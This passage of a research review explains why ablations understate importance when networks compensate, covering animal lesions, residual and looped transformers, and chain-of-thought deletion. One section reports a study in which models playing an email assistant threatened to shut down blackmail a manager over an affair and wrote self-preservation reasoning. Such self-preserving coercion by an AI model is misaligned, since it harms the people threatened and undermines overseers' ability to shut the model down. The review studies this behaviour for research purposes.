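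Random losses are less harmful because they rarely remove every neuron of one kind. The same network tolerated random losses of 70–80% of its neurons, or 40–50% if no neuron could fire faster than 80 Hz. At these limits, excitation and inhibition no longer balance because the surviving neurons can't cancel the remaining error.

The effect of removing a neuron therefore depends on how many are already missing. In the ten-unit model, removing the first unit lowers the output by 1% of its original value, while removing the last lowers it by 55%, even though the units are identical.

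Barrett and colleagues compared their predictions with existing data from three animal systems. In goldfish, inactivating the neurons on the left side of the circuit that holds the eyes in place impaired left-side eye positions but not right-side ones, which fits a recovery boundary. In the cercal system, which detects wind in crickets and cockroaches, killing one neuron didn't change how the others fired. Their model predicts this because the system represents wind direction with only four neurons and has no spare capacity. In the cat's visual cortex, neurons near a silenced group shifted their tuning towards the lost direction.

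The cercal model uses the same feedback rule as the others, so finding that the surviving neurons' responses don't change doesn't rule out a loop. The cat data don't establish a loop either. The experimenters used drugs that act too slowly to exclude synaptic plasticity, and some neurons fired less in the lost direction, which the 288-neuron model didn't reproduce. None of the original experiments was designed to test this theory, and Barrett and colleagues leave a strict test to future work.

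### When the lasting effect is exactly zero

The ten-unit loop never fully recovers because each unit's rate equals the remaining error. If the error disappeared, the units would stop firing. An integrating controller avoids this problem by adjusting its output as long as any error remains.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind:

rate of change of O = k(R − P)

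P = O + D

In a heated room, P would be the temperature, R the thermostat setting, O the heating and D the weather. The weather affects the heating only through the temperature. But in the simulation, D's correlation with P was 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero, while its correlation with O was −0.999. A diagram with arrows drawn wherever there were correlations would connect the weather directly to the heating and leave out the temperature, and with it the loop.

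Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the controller cancels the effect of D. Kennaway instead recommends changing something that ought to affect P through a visible mechanism and, if P barely moves, looking for another variable that is cancelling the change. An ablation that should matter but has almost no effect is also a reason to suspect such cancellation.

*Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) formally analyzes perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds at first to a lasting change but then returns to exactly its old value. The simplest example in the paper is a bathtub with a running tap and an open drain. Widening the drain makes water leave faster, so the water level and pressure fall, and the outflow slows until it matches the inflow again. With the paper's settings, narrowing the drain from 1.2 to 0.8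 leaves the settled outflow at 5 but raises the water level from 4.3 to 6.5.

Blom and Mooij therefore draw two causal graphs, one for the system while it is changing and one for its settled state. Drain size affects the outflow in the first graph, but only the pressure and the level in the second. They prove that if the first graph has a path from the input to a variable and the second doesn't, the variable adapts perfectly. The proof assumes that the equations have unique solutions and that a path in the first graph always produces some temporary response.

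The most direct way to detect perfect adaptation is to change the input and record the variable over time. Blom and Mooij also proved that settled measurements can be enough if the researcher knows which equation the intervention changed and assumes that the intervention changes everything downstream of it in the settled graph. For example, drain size appears in the equation for the outflow's rate of change, so under this assumption, if changing the drain size leaves the settled outflow the same, the system must be able to adapt.

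### A loop that looks like a backward chain

Blom and Mooij also modelled a chain of proteins inside cells. A stimulus activates RAS, which activates RAF, then MEK, then ERK, and ERK inhibits RAS. In their model, ERK stops changing only when MEK reaches one particular level, which doesn't depend on the stimulus. That level of MEK requires a certain level of RAF, which requires a certain level of RAS, so only ERK's settled level can change with the stimulus.

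In 500 simulated runs, the stimulus had a correlation of 0.78 with the settled level of ERK but at most 0.03 with RAS, RAF and MEK. The stimulus therefore seems to bypass these three proteins, even though they carry its signal.

Blom and Mooij then varied how strongly MEK activates ERK and applied a simple causal discovery algorithm to the settled levels. It identified MEK as a cause of RAF, and RAF as a cause of RAS. MEK does influence RAF in this model, but only around the loop, through ERK and RAS. If these results are read as direct connections, they form a one-way chain that runs opposite to the model's actual connections. Blom and Mooij say that loops like this could explain why such algorithms sometimes reverse arrows when applied to real protein data, though they don't claim that their model is realistic.

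Perfect adaptation doesn't prove there is a loop, though. Blom and Mooij cite an exhaustive search of three-node biochemical networks that found two main kinds that can adapt perfectly. One uses negative feedback. In the other, node A activates B and C, and B inhibits C, but C doesn't affect A or B. B settles at a level proportional to A, so any change in A ends up scaling the activation and inhibition of C by the same factor. If a researcher held A at half its normal level, C would change briefly and then return to its old value.

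### One-way networks that refine an estimate

Some networks with no loops behave as if the same calculation were running repeatedly. In *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) tried to explain puzzling ablation results from image classifiers. If each layer built a new representation from the previous one, removing any layer should greatly increase the error rate. This happened in VGG, an older design, where removing any one of 15 layers raised the error rate to about 90%, chance level for ten classes. Residual networks, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum. Removing almost any layer from a residual network did little harm, and so did reordering the layers in many ways.

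Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of successive layers works on a single set of features. The first layer makes a rough estimate, and the others refine it. They call this unrolled iterative estimation. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, which applies the same idea to transformers, each layer slightly updates the residual stream to improve the prediction.

Suppose the right answer is 1, the estimate starts at 0, and each of four layers closes half of the remaining gap. The table shows what each layer adds.

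| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
| Layer 1 removed | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Layer 2 removed | 0.5 | – | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Layer 4 removed | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | – | 0.875 |

When layer 2 is missing, layers 3 and 4 each add twice as much as before and restore three quarters of its contribution. They apply the same rule to whatever estimate reaches them, so they can compensate without detecting the loss. Removing any one layer leaves the final estimate at 0.875, so single ablations make all four layers look equally important, although the first adds eight times as much as the last in the intact network. One layer applied four times would produce the same numbers as four separate layers.

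Real networks only partly fit this picture. Greff and colleagues tested a 50-layer residual network on 5,000 images. In the first three of its four groups of layers, the estimates had an average error close to zero and varied less with depth, as the researchers had predicted. In the last group, the estimates were too low on average.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, used a more specific definition. If a block of layers F receives the representation h, then the loss L, a measure of how wrong the network is, changes approximately as follows:

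L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

A block refines the estimate if the last term is negative and F(h) is small. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that in every block, F(h) pointed on average in a direction that reduces the loss, most clearly in the later blocks. The early blocks changed the representation much more, and removing the first few was catastrophic in two of the four networks. So refinement describes the later blocks better than the early ones.

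They also applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output so that the values didn't explode. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. This is only weak evidence that the block had learned a reusable step, because there were about 51 such images and the overall loss on the test set got worse.

### Replacing several layers with one

If several layers do similar work, one repeated layer might be able to replace them. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained residual networks whose later blocks shared weights. The results were poor at first but improved when each repetition had its own normalisation settings. A 110-layer network with shared blocks then had an error rate of 6.62% on a standard image test, compared with 6.13% for an unshared network with three times as many weights.

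Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six tabular foundation models, which are transformers that receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. On 49 datasets, skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late layer did little or none. To see where the models recovered, Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder to read a prediction from each layer. After they skipped a layer, accuracy typically dropped and then recovered over the following layers, unless they had skipped the first layer.

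They then trained three small models from scratch: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that looped through a single layer up to six times. The single-layer model was clearly worse, but the looped model used about 20% of the six-layer model's weights and performed almost identically to it.

A loop can learn the task, but this result doesn't show that the six-layer model had learned one, because Balef and colleagues didn't replace a trained model's layers with a single repeated layer. Repeating a layer slightly improved some of their trained models, as iterative refinement would suggest. But swapping layers generally hurt performance, so the layers aren't interchangeable. The looped experiment was also small, and the looped model performed worse than the best tabular models.

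Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, came closer to a direct replacement. They trained networks made of a few repeated blocks to reproduce the output of every layer of an existing vision transformer, a type of model that processes images. For DINOv2, two blocks recovered 96% of the original's accuracy on a standard image test, and three recovered 98%. Matching every layer is stronger evidence than matching only the final answer, because it shows that repeated blocks can produce nearly the same intermediate results.

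They also found that layers within one of these groups could replace one another in DINOv2, but replacing a layer with one from another group made the model fail. Training that randomly skipped layers made the layers more alike and easier to approximate with repeated blocks, so it may encourage both repetition and tolerance of ablation.

Even so, DINOv2 has separate weights in every layer, and the repeated blocks are in a new network that imitates it. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that the imitations still need several distinct blocks and perform worse than the originals.

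### Loops, shared weights and similar work

These results involve three kinds of repetition, and an ablation means something different in each.

In a physical loop, removing a node removes it from every later cycle, and any other node in the loop may respond.

When passes share weights, as in a looped transformer, a researcher can remove a node from one pass and leave it working on the others. In one of the looped language models Wang and Reid tested, removing one direction on the second pass changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing ten directions left only 6 correct.

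Separate layers can also perform similar computations with different weights, as in DINOv2. When a node in one of these layers is ablated, no later layer contains a copy of it, so any compensation comes from different nodes.

Researchers can see from an artificial network's code and weights which kind of repetition is possible, so they don't need to infer a loop from an ablation. In a brain, the wiring is often uncertain. If a lesion there has little lasting effect, the reason could be a loop, a redundant pool, a later node that repairs the loss, or a neuron that was idle on that task.

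## What happens when a loop is interrupted on only one pass?

When a researcher removes something from a looped transformer on only one pass, later passes can restore it. Wang and Reid tested this in two looped language models, with an ordinary transformer for comparison. Similarly, when a model reasons in writing and a researcher deletes a sentence, the model can write it again a few lines later.

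### How to remove a concept from a loop

Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times. Its training scored the model's predictions at the end of every loop, which trained each loop to end in a state that the output matrix can turn into predictions. Huginn-0125 repeats only its four-layer core, 16 times in these tests. Its training scored only the final output, and each pass through the core receives the opening layers' output again. Qwen3.6-27B is the ordinary model, with 64 layers that each run once.

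Wang and Reid removed concepts rather than heads or neurons. A concept here is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to a word, such as "Italy". To find it, they measured how small changes in the stream at one depth alter the stream at a later depth, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. If the matrix J holds these averages and u is the vector that the output matrix uses to score the word, the direction is

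d = Jᵀu / |Jᵀu|

On average, a small step along d raises the word's score at the later depth more than an equally small step in any other direction. To remove the concept from the stream h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along d:

h → h − (h · d) d

For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), h becomes (0, 4). They did this at every position in the text and across a band of middle layers. In Ouro, each loop had its own set of directions, with the end of that loop as the later depth.

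### One loop or every loop

Wang and Reid removed the concept that each question depended on (such as the country in a question about its capital) and counted how many of the model's correct answers stayed correct. They then repeated the test, removing ten directions instead of one. At each position and layer, they chose the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the stream.

In the table, "all" means loops 2 to 4 in Ouro and three separate stretches of recurrences in Huginn. "Early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last stretch in Huginn. Qwen has only one pass to interrupt.

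| Correct answers kept | Ouro (of 42) | Huginn (of 28) | Qwen (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, all | 30 | 17 | 26 |
| One direction, early only | 42 | 28 | – |
| One direction, last only | 32 | 17 | – |
| Ten directions, all | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Ten directions, early only | 6 | 27 | – |
| Ten directions, last only | 0 | 0 | – |
| Control: one unrelated word | 42 | 28 | 36 |
| Control: ten random words | 37 | 26 | 35 |

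Removing one direction from Ouro's second loop changed none of the 42 answers, but removing it from the fourth loop alone changed ten. The model was therefore still using the concept that direction represents in the fourth loop, so removing it from the second evidently hadn't kept it out of later loops. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops rebuilt it.

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) explains that each Ouro loop takes the previous loop's output as its input, so loops 3 and 4 must have used what the ablation left in the stream to rebuild what it removed. The wider ablation left much less, and only six answers survived. Someone who had run only the narrow ablation would probably have concluded that loop 2 does nothing for these questions.

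The controls show that the damage depends on which directions the researcher removes. Removing an unrelated word's direction made no difference in any model, and removing ten random words' directions did little harm. But ten directions chosen to reconstruct the stream will usually account for more of it than ten random ones, so the wide ablation also removed more. The chosen directions could also include anything prominent in the stream, such as the relation the question asks about, and were not ten versions of the same concept. The drop to six answers therefore shows that loop 2 carries something the later loops can't replace, but doesn't show that it is the concept.

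A riddle about "the country shaped like a boot" suggests what the rebuilding might involve. Wang and Reid read Ouro's middle layers through the word directions and found "boots" and "footwear" in loop 1, and "Italy", which the prompt never mentions, in loops 2, 3 and 4. When they used J to carry loop 2's state across the boundary into loop 3, they could no longer recover "Italy", although loop 3's own state contained it. They infer that each loop converts its conclusions into a form close to output words, and that the next loop turns them back into concepts. If so, rebuilding might mean translating "Italy" back from the previous loop's closing state rather than working it out from the boot again. But J is an averaged linear map, so it would miss a concept that crosses the boundary in some other form.

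### An inserted answer rises and then falls

Wang and Reid also replaced concepts, which let them follow a change from loop to loop. In each of 192 trials, they replaced the stream's component along one concept's direction with a component along another's, such as one country's with another's. A trial succeeded if the answer changed to fit the inserted concept. The last three columns give successes out of 48.

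| Loops with the swap | All trials | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| 2 only | 21% | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 only | 29% | – | – | – |
| 4 only | 25% | 30 | 12 | 6 |

A fourth category, numbers, never changed under any condition. In Qwen, which has no later loop to undo a swap, 42% of trials succeeded.

To see why swaps failed, Wang and Reid recorded how highly the model ranked each answer at the end of every loop. In failed trials where they swapped only in loop 2, the inserted answer reached a median rank of 7 among all possible next tokens by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had fallen to 44 and the original answer was back in first place. These rankings are the study's most direct evidence of rebuilding, because they show that the swap took effect before later loops undid it.

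Failures in loop 4 need another explanation, because no later loop can undo the swap. Without any intervention, the original answer usually ranked first by the end of loop 2, so a swap in loop 4 had to displace an answer that was already established. In the failed trials, it raised the inserted answer only to a median rank of 11. Success rates were similar in loops 2 and 4, at 21% and 25%, even though loop 2 swaps fail because later loops undo them and loop 4 swaps fail because they come too late to change the outcome. Loop 3 may have had the highest success rate of the three because it has fewer loops after it than loop 2 and the original answer is less established than in loop 4. When the swap was held in all three loops and succeeded, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294.

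The results also varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of concept. For countries, a swap in loop 2 alone worked almost as often as one in all three loops (31 times against 33), so the later loops hardly undid it. Months and animals account for almost all of the advantage of swapping in all three loops. Wang and Reid point out that the directions for different months overlap heavily, with an average cosine of 0.67, compared with 0.36 for countries. Overlap doesn't explain the result for animals, whose directions overlap only slightly more than those of countries (0.39) but whose successes fell from 24 with all three loops to 9 with loop 2 alone.

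With 192 trials, the comparison between all three loops and loop 2 alone is fairly secure, because the 95% intervals (31–45% and 15–27%) don't overlap. The interval for loop 3 alone, 23–36%, does overlap the one for all three loops. A rerun on a version of Ouro trained further on reasoning examples gave similar results (35% for all loops and 17%, 28% and 26% for single loops). The pattern therefore holds after more training, but both versions share the same underlying model.

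### Huginn receives its input again on every pass

In Huginn, removing one direction or swapping concepts had the same effect when done only in the last stretch of recurrences as when done in all three. Interrupting only the second-to-last stretch did almost nothing, even with ten directions removed, whereas the wide ablation in Ouro's second loop did severe damage.

The likely reason is that Huginn's core receives the encoded prompt on every pass and can compute the concept again. Wang and Reid tested this by cutting off that input from recurrence 8 onwards. The median rank of the correct answer went from 11 at recurrence 7 to 2,749 at recurrence 8, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. They also substituted the encoding of a different prompt partway through, and the model gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the switch came at recurrence 12 of 16. The old answer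 faded within about two recurrences.

These tests also show that Huginn's core keeps recomputing a concept such as "Tokyo" instead of storing it. Researchers can read the concept from the second or third recurrence through to the sixteenth, which looks like a stored memory, but the core's own memory lasts about two recurrences. An early ablation in Huginn is therefore very weak evidence about whether a concept matters. It mostly tests whether the remaining recurrences are enough to compute the concept again.

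The swap results for Huginn are weaker evidence, because the model answered only 28 of the 64 questions correctly with no intervention, and the swap succeeded in only 13% of trials. Besides differing in whether they receive the input again on each pass, Ouro and Huginn differ in their training and in how much of the network they repeat. Wang and Reid had only one trained model of each kind, so they couldn't separate the effects of these differences.

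### Loops that follow the change instead of undoing it

Later passes don't always rebuild what a researcher changes. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to simulate a simple machine. The prompt gives the machine's rules and a list of 32 actions, and the model must work out the machine's state after each action. It works out one more state per loop, so the state after action 8 first appears on loop 8.

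Zhou and colleagues replaced only the hidden vector for action 8 on loop 8, using the vector from a run with different earlier actions. In each of ten models, all 237 test pairs then followed the inserted state exactly for the remaining 24 actions.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, found something similar in a model that answers chains of factual questions, where each answer is the subject of the next question. When they replaced the part of the state that encodes an intermediate answer, at a single position in the prompt, the later answers changed to match. When the replacement came from a different question but encoded the same intermediate answer, the final answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases. So the later answers depended on the content of the replacement, not just on the disturbance.

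Like Huginn, the machine simulator receives its input again on every loop, so that alone isn't enough to undo a change. When the model uses the changed state probably matters more. The simulator uses the state after action 8 on the next loop, so even if a later loop restored the original vector, the next step would already have used the inserted one. Many of Ouro's answers seem to depend on what is present in its last loop, so the loops between the change and the last one have time to undo it.

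### When a deleted sentence comes back

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before giving its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, including what the model has already written, and this creates a loop even in an ordinary transformer that runs each layer once per token.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the importance of a sentence by deleting it once. They cut the text just before the sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning, and compared the final answers with those from continuations that included the original sentence. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of outcomes have the same distribution and grows as they differ:

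counterfactual importance = KL(outcomes after deleting the sentence ‖ outcomes with the sentence)

But the model can express the same idea a few sentences later. The measure then compares traces that contain the idea with traces most of which also contain it, so the difference is small.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, addressed this by deleting the idea every time it returned. After each deletion, they looked for the sentence in the new text that was closest in meaning to the original. If it was close enough, they cut the text there and had the model continue again. The number of rounds before the idea stays away is the sentence's resilience. Their second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same formula as before but counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears:

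counterfactual++ importance = KL(outcomes when the idea never returns ‖ outcomes with the sentence)

Suppose a model chooses an action in 80% of continuations that contain a plan and 30% of those without it. If the plan is deleted once, the model rewrites it 90% of the time, so it chooses the action in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of cases. The rate drops by 5 percentage points, compared with 50 if the plan is kept out entirely. The KL divergence is about 0.007 after the single deletion and 0.58 when the plan is kept out, so by this measure a single deletion understates the plan's effect by a factor of about 80.

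Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a test in which a model plays an email assistant and learns that a manager who is having an affair is about to shut it down. They took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models (two from the Qwen family, one based on Llama, and DeepSeek R1) and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the sentences into types and the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

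With single deletions, all types of sentence looked about equally important. When the deleted idea did not return, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair. These sentences tended to come back after being deleted, so a single deletion had understated their importance. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after about one to four rounds and had a counterfactual++ importance of only 0.001 to 0.003.

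A single deletion seems to understate the importance of planning sentences more on some tasks than on others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues had already found that planning sentences stood out as important after single deletions, as did sentences that express doubt or reconsider an earlier step. They used mathematics problems, and their main results come from a 14-billion-parameter model.

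Part of the high score for planning also comes from how the continuations were selected. A model that has decided against blackmail has no reason to write a blackmail plan, so the continuations without a plan include those in which the model had turned against blackmail for other reasons. The score still counts the whole difference as an effect of the missing plan. This bias would normally raise the score for self-preservation too, so its very low score is more convincing. However, that score covers only what the models wrote, and Macar and colleagues caution that a motive could affect a model's decision without appearing in its text.

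Both measures also depend on a program to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing. Macar and colleagues set the threshold at the median similarity, which is quite low for claiming that an idea has returned, so some unrelated sentences probably counted as returns. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every sentence needs 100 continuations even before the repeated deletions begin.

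### What the remaining text can restore

As in Ouro, the recovery depends on what the researcher leaves in place. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They collected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved the first part of each into a prompt without the hint, and had the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the old text, and the rise was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence. Removing the hint at that point did not remove its influence, because it had already affected many earlier sentences.

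The remaining text can also lead a model back to its earlier reasoning when that reasoning was wrong. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives two examples from a mathematics competition, in which a model rewrote the last quarter of its solution. The model used much the same reasoning again where its solution had been correct, and made a similar mistake where it had been wrong. Two examples are too few to establish a rule.

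To stop the model from writing the idea again, Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed, blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how the model's predictions for the rest of the text changed. This is closer to a direct effect because the later text can't change, whereas deleting the sentence and letting the model continue gives a total effect. The two measures agreed only loosely across pairs of sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where the model has less text in which to compensate. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the continuations are random samples.

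### One pass or all of them

In both kinds of loop, an ablation on one pass measures only what later passes can't restore, which can be misleading. Suppose a network makes four passes, its output depends on how much of some content is present after the last one, and each pass restores half of whatever is missing when it starts.

| Content removed on | Missing at the end |
|---|---|
| Pass 1 only | 12.5% |
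| Pass 2 only | 25% |
| Pass 3 only | 50% |
| Pass 4 only | 100% |
| Every pass | 100% |

All four passes follow the same rule, but the last looks eight times as important as the first, simply because nothing comes after it.

A sustained ablation, which removes the content on every pass, prevents the rebuilding. It is the software equivalent of permanently removing a unit, as in the ten-unit loop. But it also removes every later use of the content, and those uses may have little to do with the pass the researcher is asking about. In the table, removing the content on every pass does the same damage as removing it only on pass 4, so a researcher can't learn anything about passes 1 to 3 from this result.

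Ouro's results for a single direction look much like this. Removing the concept from loops 2, 3 and 4 reduced the number of correct answers by 12, and removing it from loop 4 alone reduced it by ten. The earlier loops account for at most a small part of the damage, and a difference of two answers could easily be chance. The swap experiment is better evidence that the earlier loops matter, because holding the swap in all three loops succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 25% for loop 4 alone.

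Removing the answer's own direction from all three of those loops left Ouro with 8 of its 42 correct answers. The ablation may simply have stopped the model from producing that word at the end, so the drop isn't strong evidence that the model relies on the answer throughout. Ablations of written reasoning have the same problem. A model that isn't allowed to mention the affair again can't draft a threat to reveal it, however much or little the affair influenced its decision to make one.

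A long intervention can also cause damage itself. When Wang and Reid doubled the strength of the swap in all three loops, the success rate fell from 38% to 7%. Mu and Wang found a subtler case while testing Ouro on questions that combine two facts, such as "What color is in Bob's box?" Attention heads find a fact by matching a vector called its key, then copy another vector called its value. Ouro-2.6B's accuracy rose from about 65% in the first loop to over 99% in the third. Holding the values of the two relevant facts as they were in loop 1 pushed accuracy well below its loop 1 level. Holding both the keys and the values preserved 41% of the gain.

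Freezing more of the network therefore did less harm, so the damage can't measure only what the frozen parts contribute. Much of the damage probably came from combining old values with new keys, a mixture that never occurs when the model runs normally.

Zhou and colleagues found that freezing a vector can lower accuracy even when the vector already contains the right answer. In their machine simulators, they froze each position at the model's own vector from the loop on which its answer first became readable. In models that normally kept their answers for many more loops, accuracy fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each position four loops later did no harm. After the answer became readable, the vectors were evidently still changing in ways that the later steps needed.

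## What have lesions and silencing in animals shown about compensation?

An animal's nervous system, unlike a language model with fixed weights, can adjust its connections and the excitability of its neurons after an injury, so the effect of a lesion depends on when researchers measure it. In the experiments below, recovery takes from part of a single trial to more than two months.

### A second lesion that restores vision

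If a surgeon removes a large part of the visual cortex from one side of a cat's brain, the cat stops turning towards objects in the opposite half of its visual field. The cat starts turning towards them again if the surgeon then removes the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes and head, from the other side of the brain. Neurologists used to consider the half-blindness permanent and attributed it to the missing cortex. The recovery is the original Sprague effect, the same pattern that appeared in the Space Invaders network.

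If the missing cortex is on the right, the cat ignores things on its left. The right colliculus can also guide movements to the left, but inhibition from the other side of the brain now suppresses it. Removing the left colliculus or cutting the commissure, the bundle of fibres between the two colliculi, ends the suppression.

The first lesion alone makes the right cortex look indispensable for turning left, although the right colliculus can manage without it.

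Removing the left colliculus restored orienting, but at least some of the inhibition seems to start elsewhere and only pass through the commissure. Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1990), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior*, note that cutting fibres in the rear half of the commissure that don't connect the two colliculi is enough to restore orienting. They also restored it by destroying cells in the lateral substantia nigra, another part of the midbrain. Removing a structure can also cut fibres that merely run through it, so even when a second lesion restores a behaviour, the removed structure may not be the source of the inhibition.

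### Compensation within a session

The theory of Barrett and colleagues predicts compensation so fast that an experimenter might never record the dip before it. Experiments have caught slightly slower cases. Fetsch et al. (2018) used light to suppress neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain, and the effect on the monkeys' decisions began to fade within a single trial. *Spontaneous Functional Recovery after Focal Damage* reports that when a laser damaged a small region of rat neurons growing in a dish, signals rerouted around it in about 15 minutes, and the nearest neighbours led the recovery. Neurons in a dish have no task to perform, though, so they recovered communication rather than a function.

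Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, tracked compensation in behaviour. They studied LIP, an area of the parietal cortex whose neurons become more active as evidence builds up for one choice. Earlier experiments had left its role in doubt because silencing it produced only a small bias in Zhou and Freedman (2019) and no effect in Katz et al. (2016).

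Jeurissen and colleagues trained two monkeys to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and two others to judge which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered with an eye movement to the left or right. The researchers then silenced LIP on one side of the brain. Three monkeys received muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. The fourth had neurons with an engineered receptor that silenced them in response to a different drug.

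In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. When the evidence favoured that side, they were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 80–100% for the other side. The bias then shrank and had almost disappeared by trial 500, about half an hour into the session. The trend was clear in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth.

Recordings showed that the area stayed silent for the whole session, so the drug hadn't worn off. At the end, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly favoured the unaffected side. The monkeys had therefore compensated on the task they were practising but not on this simpler one.

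Compensation also built up over days. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias at the start of a session was smaller in later sessions, even though the drug silenced the area just as well. The fourth monkey didn't show this trend, but its drug dose varied at random between sessions, which could have hidden it.

The measurements of fading within a session use only sessions that began with a statistically significant bias. Some of those sessions will have started with an unusually large bias by chance, so this selection exaggerates the fading somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain why the bias disappeared almost completely.

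Averaging over a session can hide an effect like this. Suppose silencing initially shifts 20% of choices, and the shift falls steadily to zero over 500 trials. The average shift over a session of 1,000 trials is then 5%. Jeurissen and colleagues think fast compensation helps explain the earlier weak results. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the earlier studies did, so the earlier studies may have left enough LIP neurons working to compensate sooner. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is tentative.

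The researchers don't know which neurons compensated. Candidates include the rest of LIP, the same area on the other side of the brain, and several areas in the frontal cortex with similar responses. They suspect that connections changed during the session, perhaps because downstream areas began to rely on other sources of information.

Silencing several areas together can show that one area makes up for the loss of another, but not how. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports silencing two motor areas in mice, separately and together. Silencing either area alone while the mice waited to respond did not impair their choices. During the response itself, silencing both areas impaired the mice more than silencing one, even with a weaker laser. The researchers acknowledge that the second area may have compensated or may have been doing the same job all along.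 Distinguishing these would require measuring whether the second area's activity changes when the first is silenced.

### Recruiting other connections within a day

The swimming circuit of the sea slug *Tritonia* is simple enough for researchers to identify its neurons and connections. In *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2016) cut a bundle of fibres that carries some of those connections. Swimming got worse, then recovered within a day.

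Sakurai and colleagues traced the recovery to indirect paths between the circuit's neurons. These paths excite a neuron called VSI and contribute little in an intact slug, so they meet the definition of a backup, except that they are paths rather than single nodes.

The initial damage varied from slug to slug because it depended on the strength of one surviving connection that inhibits VSI. The same lesion can therefore give different results even in circuits with the same parts. An average over many animals would hide this variation, just as an average over many tokens hides the variation in a head's self-repair.

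### A map of sounds that recovers in three days

In *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025) destroyed individual neurons in the auditory cortex of mice after measuring what each one responded to. They played 34 short sounds and recorded thousands of neurons through a microscope every two days. For each pair of sounds, they calculated how similar the two patterns of activity were. Together, these similarities form the "map" in the title.

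In ten mice, researchers used a laser to kill an average of 34 neurons that responded strongly to sound, about 3% of the neurons they were recording. In another ten, they killed a similar number of neurons that didn't respond to sound, and in nine more they killed none. They left the targeted neurons out of the analysis at every time point, so any change in the map had to come from the surviving neurons.

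One day after the researchers killed responsive neurons, the map formed by the surviving neurons had weakened. Their responses were less consistent when a sound was repeated, and each neuron responded to a narrower range of sounds. Within three days of the ablation, the map had returned to its earlier state. Killing unresponsive neurons left the map largely unchanged.

The recovery came mainly from neurons that had not responded to sound just before the ablation. Many of these began to respond strongly, and pairs of them often favoured the same sounds. Other neurons stopped responding, so the share of responsive neurons hardly changed.

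Neurons in the auditory cortex gain and lose responses all the time, even in healthy mice, so some new responders would have appeared anyway. But response strength and the number of similarly tuned pairs rose only in mice that had lost responsive neurons. Noda and colleagues take this as evidence of an active repair process. They suggest that inhibition had been suppressing some of the new responders, as it suppresses the colliculus in the Sprague effect. Since recovery took days, they think slower changes in the circuit were also needed.

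The experiment didn't test whether the map had come to depend on the new responders. A second ablation, of those neurons alone, would show this, as joint ablations do for backup heads in GPT-2 small. The mice were only listening, so the experiment also doesn't show whether they had trouble telling sounds apart in the meantime.

The neurons did not return to normal when the map did. The surviving neurons' tuning was still narrow nine days after the ablation, and neurons were still gaining and losing responses faster than before. A researcher who compared only the maps would conclude that the circuit had recovered completely.

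When Noda and colleagues killed inhibitory neurons in six other mice, recovery took more than five days. How long a circuit takes to compensate therefore depends on which nodes it has lost as well as how many.

### A song that returns after two months

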